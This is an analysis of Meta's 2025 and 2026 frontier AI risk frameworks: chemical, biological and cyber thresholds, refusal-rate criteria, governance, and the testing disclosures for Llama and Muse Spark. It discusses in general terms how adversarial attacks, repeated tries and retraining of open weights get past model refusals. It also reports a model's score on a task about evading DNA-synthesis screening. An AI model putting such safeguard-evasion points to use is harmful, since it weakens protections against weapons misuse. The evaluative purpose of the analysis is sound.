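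The Center for AI Policy also objected to that earlier stage. Meta's first tests checked whether a model had "all" the enabling capabilities for a scenario, and the Center argued that a model which helped with only one important step would therefore escape stricter treatment. Such a model could still meet the definition of high, because significant help with one key task was enough. But the Center was right about the likely effect, since a model that lacked some of the capabilities might never reach the uplift study that would have measured its help with that step. In 2026, Meta described its first tests as "sensitive detectors for potential risk" and no longer wrote that every capability had to be present, which partly addresses the objection.

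Results from written tests and laboratory trials aren't directly comparable, so Meta had good reason to say that the science didn't support a definitive number. But it could have chosen a provisional one, as Gupta and colleagues did.

Meta's 2026 policy sets a numerical cutoff for hacking. A model gets ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking challenges. If it solves fewer than 75% of them in every category, Meta concludes that the model is moderate or lower and needs no harder tests. If it reaches 75% in any category, it counts as provisionally high until Meta has finished the harder tests. The policy has no equivalent cutoff for chemical and biological capabilities. The percentages it gives in that area are for refusals, which are a safeguard.

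For chemistry and biology, Meta says it compares results "where possible" with a level of performance that it believes would remove an existing obstacle, such as the performance of human specialists. This comparison can't determine the rating alone. The 13 open-weight models in the Beam report already outscored typical expert biologists on laboratory questions, so if that were enough to cross the threshold, many models that anyone can download would already have crossed it. Otherwise, Meta's experts have to decide what else a model must do.

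Choosing a number in advance prevents anyone from adjusting it after seeing the result. Without one, Meta's experts could find a gain of 8 points, decide that it is not substantial, and release the model without breaking any rule. Outsiders could not show that the model had crossed a threshold. However, a company can train a model to score just below a fixed number, and a badly chosen number gives false confidence. If Meta published a provisional number and the reasons for any exception, readers could see when it departed from that number.

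### How other companies draw the line

Like other developers, Meta doesn't define how much uplift would cross its thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum compared the biological thresholds that six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had in May 2025. It found that they were all variations on whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or use a biological threat, compared with other resources. All six members qualified the help with a word like "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The Forum acknowledged that this leaves developers to use their own judgement and makes their results hard to compare.

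CB 1 is Meta's version of this shared threshold, but Meta divides it into two levels. Amazon and Anthropic, for example, described a single level at which a model gives non-experts enough help. Meta's 2025 framework rated a model high if it helped novices a great deal and critical if it was essential to their success.

The companies also choose different baselines. Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023 and OpenAI with the tools available in 2021, while Meta and Amazon used what was currently available. In the example of model B and its rival, a baseline from 2021 or 2023 would exclude the rival, so the gain would be about 30 successes, compared with two if the rival were included. The Forum sees merit in both approaches. A fixed baseline year keeps each release from raising the baseline for the next, but it may become unrealistic as the world changes.

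Anthropic's threshold also described the attackers more specifically, as people with funding and up to a year, but no initial expertise. Meta's CB 1 scenarios specify only a small group with low or moderate skill. A tester using Anthropic's description would have reason to doubt that a six-hour exercise like the Llama study was adequate, while a tester using Meta's could consider it sufficient.

Meta's list is also broader than the shared threshold in whom it covers. The Forum found full agreement only on the importance of measuring help to people with little skill, but Meta and some other companies also set thresholds for experts. Thresholds for experts are harder to test because there are few relevant experts and many of them could do much of the work without a model.

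The Forum recommended using the shared threshold mainly to decide when a model needs further assessment or more safeguards, because someone with the right information may still need a laboratory and dangerous materials. Meta's 2025 rules were stricter and barred the release of a model rated high for significant uplift. The 2026 rules are closer to the Forum's advice, and they applied when Meta rated Muse Spark high before safeguards.

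The Forum also recommended basing the decision on several kinds of evidence, such as knowledge tests, attempts by experts to draw out dangerous answers, and uplift studies, rather than on a single evaluation. It conceded that nobody yet knows which combination is enough.

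## What must Meta do when a threshold is crossed, and who decides?

Meta has committed to certain measures if it rates a model high or critical. It rewrote both the measures and the definitions in April 2026, and the table compares the two versions. Under both, Meta may release a model it rates moderate.

| Level | Frontier AI Framework, 2025 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High | "Do not release." Meta limits access to a core research team and adds safeguards to reduce the risk to moderate. | "Deploy with mitigations." Meta tightens access to the weights. It may deploy the model once it has confirmed that safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. |
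| Critical | "Stop development." Meta limits access to a small number of experts and pauses work while it looks for safeguards and for other barriers to the catastrophe. | "Develop with mitigations." Meta tightens access to the weights and continues development only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". The condition for deployment is the same as for a high model. |

### How much did the rewrite change?

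In the change log of the 2026 policy, Meta wrote that all the thresholds "now permit proceeding" with sufficient safeguards. This overstates the change for high-risk models. The 2025 policy said "do not release" for these models, but Meta already intended to reduce their risk to moderate, and it could then release them. Under either version, Meta could have offered a high-risk model to the public if filters on its servers had cut the model's help to novices to an insignificant amount.

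The larger change for high models is that Meta now needs "strong additional evidence" that its safeguards withstand attacks before it deploys such a model externally. In 2025, it listed examples of safeguards, such as further training, misuse filters and blocking users in certain places, but didn't explain how it would show that they were good enough. The 2026 version also clearly covers Meta's own apps. The 2025 text was ambiguous about these. Its definition of "release" included Meta's products, but in one passage Meta promised only not to release a high model "externally".

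The 2026 version is vaguer about who can use a model rated high risk. The 2025 version limited access to a core research team, while the 2026 version requires "heightened access controls", which could allow access for many more employees.

The change could be substantial for critical models. In 2025, Meta promised to pause development as soon as a model appeared to uniquely enable a threat scenario. The 2026 table contains no automatic pause and doesn't define "acceptable levels". Elsewhere in the policy, Meta says it will continue development only if safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. It also concedes that the security a critical model needs is "functionally incompatible with continued active development". Under this stricter passage, work on a critical model would stop until the safeguards were ready, much as in 2025, but if Meta follows the table alone, its executives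 could decide that a higher risk was acceptable and continue training.

### The 2025 procedure for a critical finding

After pausing development, Meta would have reduced the risk as far as it could and looked for other barriers to the catastrophe. If it found a barrier, it would have added it to the framework as a new threat scenario and rated the model again. If it found none, it would have kept development paused until there were adequate safeguards.

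Suppose a model lets novices do complex laboratory work that they couldn't otherwise do, and Meta's safeguards don't prevent this. Meta's experts conclude that the novices would still have no way to deliver a weapon. They write a delivery scenario, test the model on it, and find that the model is little help. Meta then lowers the model's risk level from critical to high and resumes development.

The objection is that this procedure lets Meta redefine the threshold after a model has met it. The model in the example was critical because it uniquely enabled one scenario, and adding a second scenario doesn't change that. Its rating can drop only if Meta decides that the first scenario wasn't enough to cause the catastrophe after all. If a later version of the model overcame the delivery barrier, Meta could repeat the procedure and have the experts look for a third barrier.

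In Meta's defence, the catastrophe it wants to prevent stays the same throughout, and experts who write scenarios in advance will overlook some barriers. Without a way to correct the scenarios, Meta might have to abandon a model that couldn't cause the harm. The lower rating, "high", still barred release, so its main effect was to let development resume. But further training might help the model overcome the barrier that had justified the lower rating. Meta could have answered much of the objection by having outsiders confirm each new barrier before work resumed, but it promised to involve outside experts only "where relevant".

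Meta dropped these steps in 2026. It can still add or remove scenarios, but it now promises to review the policy at least once a year and to justify each change in the change log. But the first log under that promise lists the main changes of April 2026 without reasons, and it leaves out Meta's rewriting of several chemical and biological scenarios.

### How many harmful answers may a model give?

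The 2026 policy gives one numerical example of adequate safeguards against biological misuse. It uses BioTIER, a refusal test covering information that could support the development of biological weapons, hosted by the biosecurity organization SecureBio. If Meta has rated a model above moderate, the model with its safeguards must refuse or give a safe response at least 80% of the time. Under a typical set of adversarial attacks (prompts designed to get around refusals), the minimum is 40%. Meta calls the example illustrative and says it may require more when a model's capabilities or the way it is deployed increase the risk.

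Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the first rate permits up to 200 unsafe answers and the second up to 600. The second figure depends on how one reads Meta's requirement of 40% "against all adversarial attacks". If a request counts as safe only when the model withstands every attack on it, at most 600 requests can get unsafe answers. If each attack is a separate test, two attacks could each succeed on 600 requests, and together they would get unsafe answers to at least 600 and possibly all 1,000.

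Refusal rates like these would hinder an impatient attacker much more than a persistent one. Suppose a project requires answers to ten questions, and each attack has an independent 60% chance of getting an answer. Someone who tries each question once has about a 0.6% chance of getting all ten answers. With up to three tries per question, the chance is about 52%. Real attempts aren't independent. A model that has refused a question once will often refuse it again, so persistence would probably help less than this. An answer that counts as unsafe may also be wrong. If Meta hosts the model, it may notice the repeated attempts and block the user.

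A model could also have a high average score and still fail on the most dangerous topic. If 200 of the 1,000 requests concern that topic, a model could answer all of them, refuse the other 800 and still score 80%. Meta says that its tests must cover the relevant threat scenarios thoroughly and that it typically prioritizes the topics most likely to lead to real harm, but it hasn't published a minimum for each topic.

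It is hard to see how a 40% rate could reduce a model's risk to moderate, the level at which it "could not substantially contribute" to any threat scenario. A model that answers six out of ten harmful requests under attack might contribute a lot. Meta can reply that the rates are only part of its criteria and that it continues to monitor its safeguards after deployment.

That reply doesn't work for open weights, since Meta can't monitor private copies. Somebody who retrains a copy to remove its refusals might get answers to nearly all 1,000 requests, whether the released version refused 800 or 990. Meta promises to consider such attackers when it tests an open model's safeguards, but the BioTIER example sets no minimum refusal rate after retraining. Meta wrote in its announcement of the policy that the same standards apply to open and closed models. If it applies them strictly, a high rating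 should normally keep a model's weights private, even though the label no longer reads "Do not release".

### How do benefits enter the decision?

In 2025, Meta wrote that it would consider risks and benefits when deciding how to develop and release any model below the critical level. The benefits of a model at the high level could affect how Meta developed it but couldn't justify releasing it, because the ban on release had no exception for useful models. At the moderate level, benefits could affect both development and release.

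Meta had a reasonable case for including benefits in the decision. A company that looked only at risks would have no reason to release anything, and a safeguard that blocks all questions about biology would also block students and medical researchers. But Meta admitted that it had no good way to measure benefits. It wrote that the value of scientific research, for example, is extremely difficult to quantify, and that even economic gains involve "subjective judgement" about how much they matter to society.

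Hopes for a model's benefits could bias its risk rating. The framework set no fixed number for "significant" uplift, so Meta's experts might be more willing to call a gain insignificant if they expected the model to speed up drug discovery. Having separate groups assess risks and benefits could prevent this, but the framework didn't require it. The 2026 version no longer states that Meta will weigh benefits for every model below critical, though its section on benefits is otherwise almost unchanged.

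### Who at Meta decides?

In 2025, "a leadership team" decided whether to approve a release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Meta didn't identify the team further. In 2026, Meta named two decision-makers, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Together they assign the model's risk level before accounting for safeguards. After a review of the risk that remains with safeguards in place (the residual risk), one or both of them decide whether to deploy the model.

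The policy is inconsistent about who must approve a model. One passage lets the Chief AI Officer "or" the Director approve it, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. Neither passage clearly gives the Director a veto, and the Chief AI Officer supervises the Director, so the Chief AI Officer would probably prevail if the two disagreed.

Naming the posts makes it easier to hold someone responsible for a bad decision, but the Chief AI Officer has strong reasons to want models released. Alexandr Wang held the post in October 2026, when *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) described how a phone call led to the creation of Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's main AI group. Meta's finance chief had warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Wang may well take the risks seriously, but a company that wants an impartial decision wouldn't normally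 give it to the executive most closely associated with the success of its models.

Employees who think Meta has broken its policy can report this, anonymously if they wish, and Meta promises to protect them from retaliation. Their reports go to the company's internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director, so a complaint that the Chief AI Officer approved a dangerous model would also go to that officer. According to the policy, the internal governance function also reviews risk management periodically, and Meta's board oversees the company's compliance. The April version gave the board no part in approving a model.

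### The plan for independent directors

On 10 August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta would give its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay about his plans for AI, he called "balance of power" the foundation of safety. Reporter.gr's *Πέντε πράγματα που πρέπει να γνωρίζετε για το μανιφέστο του Ζάγκερμπεγκ* reports that he made the change because no one, including him, should be solely responsible for deciding how superintelligence develops. He urged other companies to adopt similar arrangements.

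If Meta carries out this plan, the executives who want to launch a model will no longer set the criteria alone. The directors could, for instance, reject a 40% rate under attack. It is less clear whether they could stop a particular release. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that the board will be able to "review" whether releases meet the criteria, while the publication Sources describes a new committee that can "audit" them. Reporter.gr goes further, reporting that the board will decide whether new models meet the criteria. Even a late audit of a hosted model would be useful, because Meta could withdraw the model or improve its safeguards, but once Meta has published a model's weights, an audit could only improve the next decision.

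A month earlier, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) had proposed a demanding standard for such bodies in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. Both sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta launched in 2019 as an independent check on its platforms, so they have experience of overseeing Meta but also an interest in presenting their own institution as a model. They argue that overseers need binding authority, secure funding and control over their own membership. They also argue that overseers should publish their decisions and that the company shouldn't be able to change the standards whenever they become inconvenient. Meta's plan partly meets the condition on standards, since the directors would have to approve the criteria. A committee of Meta's board would find it harder to meet the condition on membership.

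Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta. CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares* (2026) put his share of the votes at about 60.6%, though he owned only 13.4% of the company. Someone with most of the votes can normally choose the directors, so directors who block a model he wants to release may lose their seats. In October 2026, Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, reported that a group of Chan Zuckerberg holding companies had approved a new company charter. They held about 56.1% of the votes, so they didn't need any other shareholder's support.

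The negotiations over that charter suggest the directors still have some influence. A special committee of independent directors had to recommend the change. According to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg’s Meta deal explained*, the three directors who handled the talks considered resigning if Zuckerberg refused to compromise. He eventually accepted limits on how many shares he could sell without losing voting power, but CNA reports he rejected terms that would have ended his special voting rights if, for example, he left the company. The directors may be able to win changes to the safety criteria but would find it hard to enforce a decision he strongly opposed. A dispute over safety might also attract more public attention than one over shares, which could strengthen the directors' position.

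### Can anyone outside Meta enforce the rules?

The 2026 policy gives no outside body the power to block a release or punish Meta for breaking its own rules. It mentions regulation several times but names no statute, regulator or penalty. The Seoul commitments are voluntary. National or state law could still make some of the policy's promises binding, depending on where Meta develops and offers its models.

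The policy's main check is publication. Meta promises to publish a preparedness report for each frontier model release, in which it must describe its safeguards, give its reasons for deploying the model, and explain any redactions as far as is safe. It also promises to update a report promptly if something changes its risk assessment, such as a major incident or a decision to publish the weights of a previously closed model.

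Readers can use these reports to compare Meta's decisions with its rules, which wasn't possible for Llama 3.1. But Meta promises to publish them "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", which doesn't necessarily mean beforehand. For an open model, critics might then find a serious mistake only after the weights were public. Meta also decides which models count as frontier. Any model trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations qualifies automatically. Other models qualify if Meta judges them "reasonably likely" to be more capable in a dangerous area than existing ones, or at least as advanced as a model it has already judged dangerous without safeguards.

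Government testing could provide an independent check before release, but it too is voluntary in the United States. Reporter.gr describes a presidential order that provides a 30-day test period for new models. Zuckerberg objected that 30 days is a long time at the current pace of development. He proposed instead that companies give the government unfinished versions of their models during training. Officials could then spot a dangerous capability earlier, but they would still need to test the finished model, which might be able to do more.

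Open-weight models may not get even this check. The Straits Times reports, citing two people familiar with the discussions, that the Trump administration told developers in August 2026 that it would not put such models through the voluntary tests. If so, the government would test only models that a company can still withdraw after release, which isn't possible with open weights. For a model like Llama, the decision would rest almost entirely on Meta's own testing.

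## What did Meta disclose for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4?

Meta released Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4 after the July 2024 study and before it began publishing preparedness reports in 2026. Its disclosures about chemical and biological testing for these models are mostly a few sentences on CBRNE risks in the model cards. It reported a brief finding for the Llama 3.2 vision models and no result for Llama 3.3 or Llama 4.

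### Llama 3.2

Llama 3.2 included text models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and vision models with 11 billion and 90 billion, which accept images as well as text. *Llama 3.2 11B Vision*, Meta's card for both vision models, cites the company's uplift test of Llama 3.1 and reports "additional targeted evaluations", but doesn't name them or give any scores. Meta found it "unlikely" that image understanding had increased the models' scientific capabilities compared with Llama 3.1. For cyberattacks, it relied on the Llama 3.1 testing because it considered vision mostly irrelevant to hacking.

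The finding is plausible for text-only questions. On tests of general knowledge, mathematics and multilingual mathematics, the 11-billion-parameter model scored exactly the same as the smallest Llama 3.1 model, and the 90-billion-parameter model scored exactly the same as the 70-billion-parameter one. Meta had presumably kept the language part of each Llama 3.1 model and added a component that reads images.

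The effect of image input on uplift is harder to judge. The larger vision model solved 60.3% of a set of college-level problems that include pictures, which Llama 3.1 couldn't attempt. Image input might add little for someone writing a plan, who can usually describe a chart in words, but it might be more useful in a laboratory, where a photograph of a failed experiment is harder to describe. The 2024 study included no laboratory work, so it didn't test this, and Meta's finding about "scientific capabilities" doesn't clearly cover it either.

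For the whole Llama 3.2 release, Meta's *Responsible AI* reports "thorough risk assessments" of the fine-tuned models and measures to reduce harmful material in the training data. Meta later added quantized versions of the lightweight models, which store each parameter less precisely to save memory. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* says these have "the same levels of trust and safety" as its other models because Meta used its own data and frameworks to train and evaluate them. This argument is weak in general, because two models can share training data and still behave differently. The weakness matters less here, because a model with 1 billion parameters is very unlikely to give someone planning an attack help that one with 70 billion couldn't.

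### When can an old result cover a new model?

Human studies are slow and expensive, so repeating one for every small update would be wasteful. If a study rules out uplift above a certain size, the same limit should hold for a new model that is no better than the old one at anything a planner needs. A stronger model might exceed that limit. For that model, the old study provides at best a lower bound on uplift, which doesn't limit how large the uplift could be.

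"No better" has to include how readily the model answers. If the participants in the original study used a model that often refused, a weaker model that refuses less could help them more. The new model also needs to work with the same kinds of tools and raise no new kind of threat. The original result has to be informative too, but Meta never published a confidence interval for the 2024 study, so outsiders don't know what upper limit on uplift it supports for the later models.

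Meta released Llama 3.3, a text model with 70 billion parameters, in December 2024. Meta wrote in *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* that it had performed "uplift testing" for "the Llama 3 family of models". It reported no chemical or biological test of Llama 3.3 itself, and no result.

The table compares Meta's own scores for the newer models and the two that participants used in 2024. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. MMLU Pro covers a wider range of academic subjects.

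| Model | In the 2024 study? | GPQA Diamond | MMLU Pro | Text it can take in at once (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | 48.0% | 66.4% | 128,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 49.0% | 73.3% | 128,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 50.5% | 68.9% | 128,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | No | 57.2% | 74.3% | 10 million |
| Llama 4 Maverick | No | 69.8% | 80.5% | 1 million |

Llama 3.3 beat the largest Llama 3.1 model (405B) by about three questions on GPQA Diamond, which could easily be chance, and did worse on MMLU Pro. It was somewhat better at mathematics (77.0% against 73.8%). If the 405B model really gave planners no significant help, there is little reason to think Llama 3.3 would.

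An uplift study measures how much a model helps each user, but the danger also depends on how many people can use it. Llama 3.3 is roughly as capable as the 405-billion-parameter model and needs about a sixth of the memory. Wider access adds no danger if the model gives users no help, but if the 2024 study missed a small benefit, Llama 3.3 put that benefit within reach of many more people.

### Llama 4

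Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. This was its first major release since it published its Frontier AI Framework two months earlier.

The earlier study couldn't cover these models. Maverick answered about 41 more GPQA Diamond questions correctly than the largest Llama 3.1 model. Before the later stage of training, the two were much closer (62.9% against 61.6% on MMLU Pro), so Maverick may not contain much more knowledge than its predecessor, but it uses that knowledge better. Maverick and Scout also accept images as input. Scout's context window could hold roughly 900 scientific papers at once, compared with perhaps a dozen for Llama 3.1, although a model may not use so much text well.

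Meta had also worked on making Llama 4 refuse fewer harmless requests. This helps ordinary users, but many of the questions in a planning exercise look harmless one at a time. A compressed version of Scout fits on a single Nvidia H100 processor, while the largest Llama 3.1 model needed 16 in its original format.

Meta ran new tests for Llama 4. The model card for both Llama 4 models, *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* (2025), reports "expert-designed and other targeted evaluations" of whether Llama 4 could meaningfully increase malicious actors' ability to plan or carry out chemical or biological attacks. Meta didn't report the results.

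The card's passage on chemical and biological weapons has no conclusion about risk, which stands out because the same card has one for hacking. Meta said its staff had identified the capabilities a catastrophic cyberattack would require and built challenges to test for them, and it concluded that the models "do not introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes".

Meta also mentioned red teaming and tests for violations of its content policies in this area, which mainly measure refusals rather than uplift. Meta listed the red team's specialities as cybersecurity, adversarial machine learning, integrity and multilingual content, but it also consulted subject-matter experts when setting the team's goals.

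The card contains no risk rating. Meta's 2025 rules allowed it to release only models it rated as moderate risk, so the release implies that rating, unless Meta broke its own policy or never formally rated the models.

Meta also did not publish a technical report for Llama 4 like the one for Llama 3. The European Open Source AI Index, which tracks how open models are, found no preprint on Llama 4, only a general introduction on Meta's website. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), whose title resembles that of the 2024 Llama 3 paper, is an independent summary of public material and "not an official Meta publication".

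Meta also reported no human uplift study in the Llama 4 card. That could be consistent with the framework, which let Meta rule out a scenario using capability tests without human participants. The new evaluations may have been those tests. But Maverick scored 69.8% on GPQA Diamond, which makes it harder to assume that the model lacked the graduate-level scientific knowledge on Meta's list of capabilities for CB 1, though the benchmark covers physics as well as biology and chemistry. If Maverick had every capability on the list, the framework called for a closer assessment. Meta hasn't published whether it did one.

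### How outsiders rated the disclosure

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, compared seven companies on whether they had run human uplift trials. It listed one trial for Anthropic and "None" for Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI.

It described Anthropic's controlled trial, in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The trial was so small that it could reliably detect only a very large effect, but readers can work that out from the published group size. They also know that refusals didn't hold the participants back. For Meta's 2024 study, the group size isn't public, and readers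 can't tell whether refusals affected the results.

The "None" for Meta in the Future of Life Institute's sheet probably means that Meta had published no human trial for Llama 4, which fits the model card. Meta had reported a human study a year earlier. The sheet doesn't give its criteria, but the institute probably counted only trials of the companies' newer models, since OpenAI also got "None" despite its 2024 study of GPT-4. It is less likely that the institute rejected Meta's study for being poorly documented, because OpenAI's was documented much better.

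Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, published in December 2025, gives a more detailed assessment. CRFM, the Center for Research on Foundation Models, scored Meta 0 or 1 on each of a long list of disclosures about Llama 4. The table shows the scores most relevant to chemical and biological testing.

| What earned a point | Meta's score |
|---|---|
| A complete list of the risks considered | 1 |
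| Explicit risk thresholds and what happens when a model crosses them | 1 |
| Precise results for most of the listed risks, published with the model | 0 |
| Code and prompts that let outsiders repeat the risk tests | 0 |
| The names of outside evaluators who tested the model before release, and the terms of their work | 0 |
| Results of the risk tests before and after safety training | 0 |

Stanford CRFM noted that Meta describes a process for assessing residual risk but doesn't disclose the results. Meta therefore got credit for publishing its thresholds but not for showing where Llama 4 stood against them.

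The scores measure openness, not safety, so a company could publish alarming results and earn more points than Meta did. A zero for outside evaluators doesn't prove that nobody outside Meta tested Llama 4, and Meta could have earned that point by disclosing that there had been no such evaluation. The scoring is also coarse. A company needed results for most of its listed risks to earn the point for risk evaluation, so one good result on biological weapons wouldn't have been enough.

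Other developers also leave gaps in how they describe their tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared several model reports with a reporting standard called STREAM. All of them were weak on examples of test material and on the detailed conditions under which testers elicited a model's abilities. For Llama 4, Meta also left out the result.

### What could Meta have published safely?

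Meta gave no reason in the cards for leaving out its chemical and biological results. It may have wanted to protect trade secrets, which its 2026 policy lets it redact, or to avoid helping attackers. Questions written by weapons experts could show an attacker which problems the experts consider important, and scores for each stage of an attack could show where a model is most useful. Published questions also tend to end up in the training data of later models, which can then score well from memory.

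These reasons for withholding information apply to the contents of a test, but not to whether people took part, how many did, or whether the tested version of Llama 4 could refuse requests. The equivalent details of Anthropic's trial are public. Meta could also have said what kinds of expert designed the evaluations and whether anyone outside the company checked the conclusion.

The risk rating would have been the easiest thing for Meta to publish. It would have told attackers nothing useful, because releasing Llama 4 already implied that Meta rated its risk as moderate. Publishing the rating would also have given other readers a definite claim to hold Meta to if later tests contradicted it.

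## How did Meta test Muse Spark, the successor to Llama?

Meta gave no risk rating for Llama 4, but it published two for Muse Spark, which it launched on 8 April 2026. For chemical and biological weapons, it rated the model high risk before safeguards and moderate or lower with them. The evidence for both ratings is in Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April. On launch day, Fortune (2026) reported that the model had a 98% refusal rate on one test related to biological weapons.

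Muse Spark runs on Meta's servers and powers Meta AI, the assistant in the company's apps. Because Meta kept the weights private, it assumed that attackers couldn't retrain the model and didn't test for retraining. Meta was much clearer than in 2024 about which version it tested. For capability tests, it used the ordinary model where it could, and a helpful-only version where refusals would have lowered the scores. It measured refusals on Meta AI, which adds protections around the model.

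### Tests of scientific skill

Meta first tested dual-use skills, which are useful both for ordinary research and for making weapons. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, developed three of the tests, which mostly cover laboratory troubleshooting. The table gives Meta's results as percentages. The last row averages five scores. For Llama 4 Maverick, this average was calculated from Meta's figures.

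| Test | What it asks of a model | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses | 49.7 | 49.5 | 46.9 | 26.1 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Troubleshoot work in molecular biology | 54.4 | 51.9 | 48.0 | 41.2 |
| Human Pathogens Capabilities Test (HPCT) | Show practical knowledge of work with dangerous pathogens | 55.7 | 63.0 | 64.3 | 44.9 |
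| Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, biology | Answer questions on hazardous concepts | 88.4 | 88.7 | 90.1 | 85.9 |
| Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, chemistry | Answer questions on hazardous concepts | 85.6 | 81.0 | 85.6 | 77.1 |
| ProtocolQA | Find the error in a laboratory procedure | 87.3 | 77.5 | 89.9 | 64.7 |
| BioDesign Tools | Solve research problems with biology software | 46.2 | 58.5 | 59.5 | 17.7 |

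Muse Spark scored well above the expert baseline on the VCT and about the same as its main rivals. Meta left Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 out of the comparison because Claude refused too many of the questions.

The last column gives results that were missing from the Llama 4 model card a year earlier. Muse Spark scored nearly twice as high as Maverick on the VCT but only 2.5 points higher on the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The Proxy has become so easy that it no longer distinguishes a model that knows the concepts from one that can also solve practical problems. Meta acknowledges that leading models have "largely saturated" it.

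Muse Spark scored higher than GPT-5.4 on ProtocolQA, but models could skip questions and Meta scored only those they attempted, so a model could raise its score by skipping hard questions. For example, a model that answers all of 100 questions and gets 80 right scores 80%, but one that skips the 20 hardest and gets 72 of the remaining 80 right scores 90%. The lead is probably real, though, because when Meta later removed the option to skip, an updated Muse Spark scored 88.0% and the newer GPT-5.5 scored 78.2%.

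Other tests gave the model software and a task with several steps. In SecureBio's ABC Bench, Muse Spark scored 96.8 out of 100 for designing pieces of DNA and 92.3 for programming a laboratory robot. It scored 54.1 for altering DNA sequences to evade the screening of synthetic DNA orders. GPT-5.4 and Gemini refused this task so often that Meta gave no scores for them.

Muse Spark was weaker on BioDesign Tools, which Meta developed with the AI company Faculty and outside specialists. Meta wrote that Muse Spark performed "on par with or above" its peers on all but one of the five tasks. That description is generous because GPT-5.4 scored 3 to 40 points higher on all five, although chance could explain the smaller gaps. These tasks are most relevant to skilled people who want to modify an organism, so Muse Spark may be less useful to them than its rivals.

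Because these skills have ordinary uses too, Meta wanted more direct evidence, so it also tested tasks from the work of an attack itself.

### Tests of the bottlenecks

Meta uses "bottleneck" to mean an obstacle that, unless overcome, would stop an attacker or limit the attack's success. Meta and Faculty wrote 44 tasks about these bottlenecks, covering chemical threats, biological threats and operational matters such as planning and secrecy. They favoured important tasks that came up in many kinds of attack and that a language model could plausibly help with.

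For each task, Meta sampled up to ten complete procedures from the model and graded them against a list of points that experts had approved. Meta called the model's help "possibly enabling" if the procedures earned at least 50% of the points on average, and "likely enabling" if they earned at least 70%. The published scores are the share of tasks on which a model reached at least 50%. Meta compared Muse Spark with three open-weight models that it didn't name.

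| Bottleneck | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7% (10 of 15) | 53.3% (8 of 15) | 0% (0 of 15) | 0% (0 of 13) |
| Biological threats | 50.0% (8 of 16) | 56.3% (9 of 16) | 25% (4 of 16) | 29% (4 of 14) |
| Operational execution | 92% (12 of 13) | 92% (12 of 13) | 62% (8 of 13) | 33% (2 of 6) |

(Model C has fewer tasks because Meta excluded those it refused. In its text, Meta gives Muse Spark's biological score as 53%, but its table and chart both give 50%.)

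Muse Spark's score of 66.7% means that its answers earned at least half the points on two-thirds of the tasks, not that it can do two-thirds of the work of making a chemical weapon. An answer could earn half the points and still contain a mistake that would ruin the work. Meta's experts had listed such "critical failures" for each task, but Meta left them out of the scores because the experts disagreed about how to define them. Several of the chemical tasks also shared a format, so success on one made success on the others more likely.

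The scores could also be too low. Meta ran the tests on isolated computers to protect the material, so the models couldn't search the web, read documents or use other tools. It calls the results a lower bound and expects a full system to do significantly better. Even the helpful-only version of Muse Spark declined some tasks. Meta found a way around most of the refusals, applied it to every model, and excluded the remaining refusals.

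Open model A graded all the answers, including its own. Automatic grading is quick and consistent, but a language model may favour answers that resemble what it would write. Meta also asked a separate group of chemical and biological security specialists to read a selection of Muse Spark's answers. They agreed that, without safeguards, Muse Spark could lower the barriers for an attacker. Their agreement matters more than the exact percentages because it doesn't depend on the automatic grading.

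### What the open models imply about marginal risk

Muse Spark reached the 50% mark on 30 of the 44 tasks, and open model A reached it on 29. Anyone can download model A, so Muse Spark would give an attacker little extra help. By that comparison, the marginal risk of releasing Muse Spark was small, even without safeguards.

The tests were too small to establish that the two models are equally dangerous. If the 15 chemical tasks were a random sample of all such tasks, the 95% confidence interval for Muse Spark's 66.7% score would run from about 42% to 85%. Model A may also have scored its own answers too high. Running a large open model takes some skill and expensive hardware, while Meta AI is available to anyone who uses the company's apps, so an unprotected Muse Spark could have given the same help to many more people.

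Muse Spark's scores on the chemical tasks look ordinary next to model A's. If Meta had compared it only with models B and C, which passed none of those tasks, Muse Spark would have looked like a large and worrying advance.

Meta rated Muse Spark high, although it could have used model A to argue for a moderate rating. Its policy doesn't say whether a model can "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario when a rival offers similar help, but Meta decided that it can, at least in this case.

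If Muse Spark's scores justify a high rating, model A's nearly identical scores should justify one too, and model A's developer can't add safeguards to the copies people already have. Meta had a good reason not to name model A, since that would tell attackers which model to download. But without the name, other researchers can't check the result.

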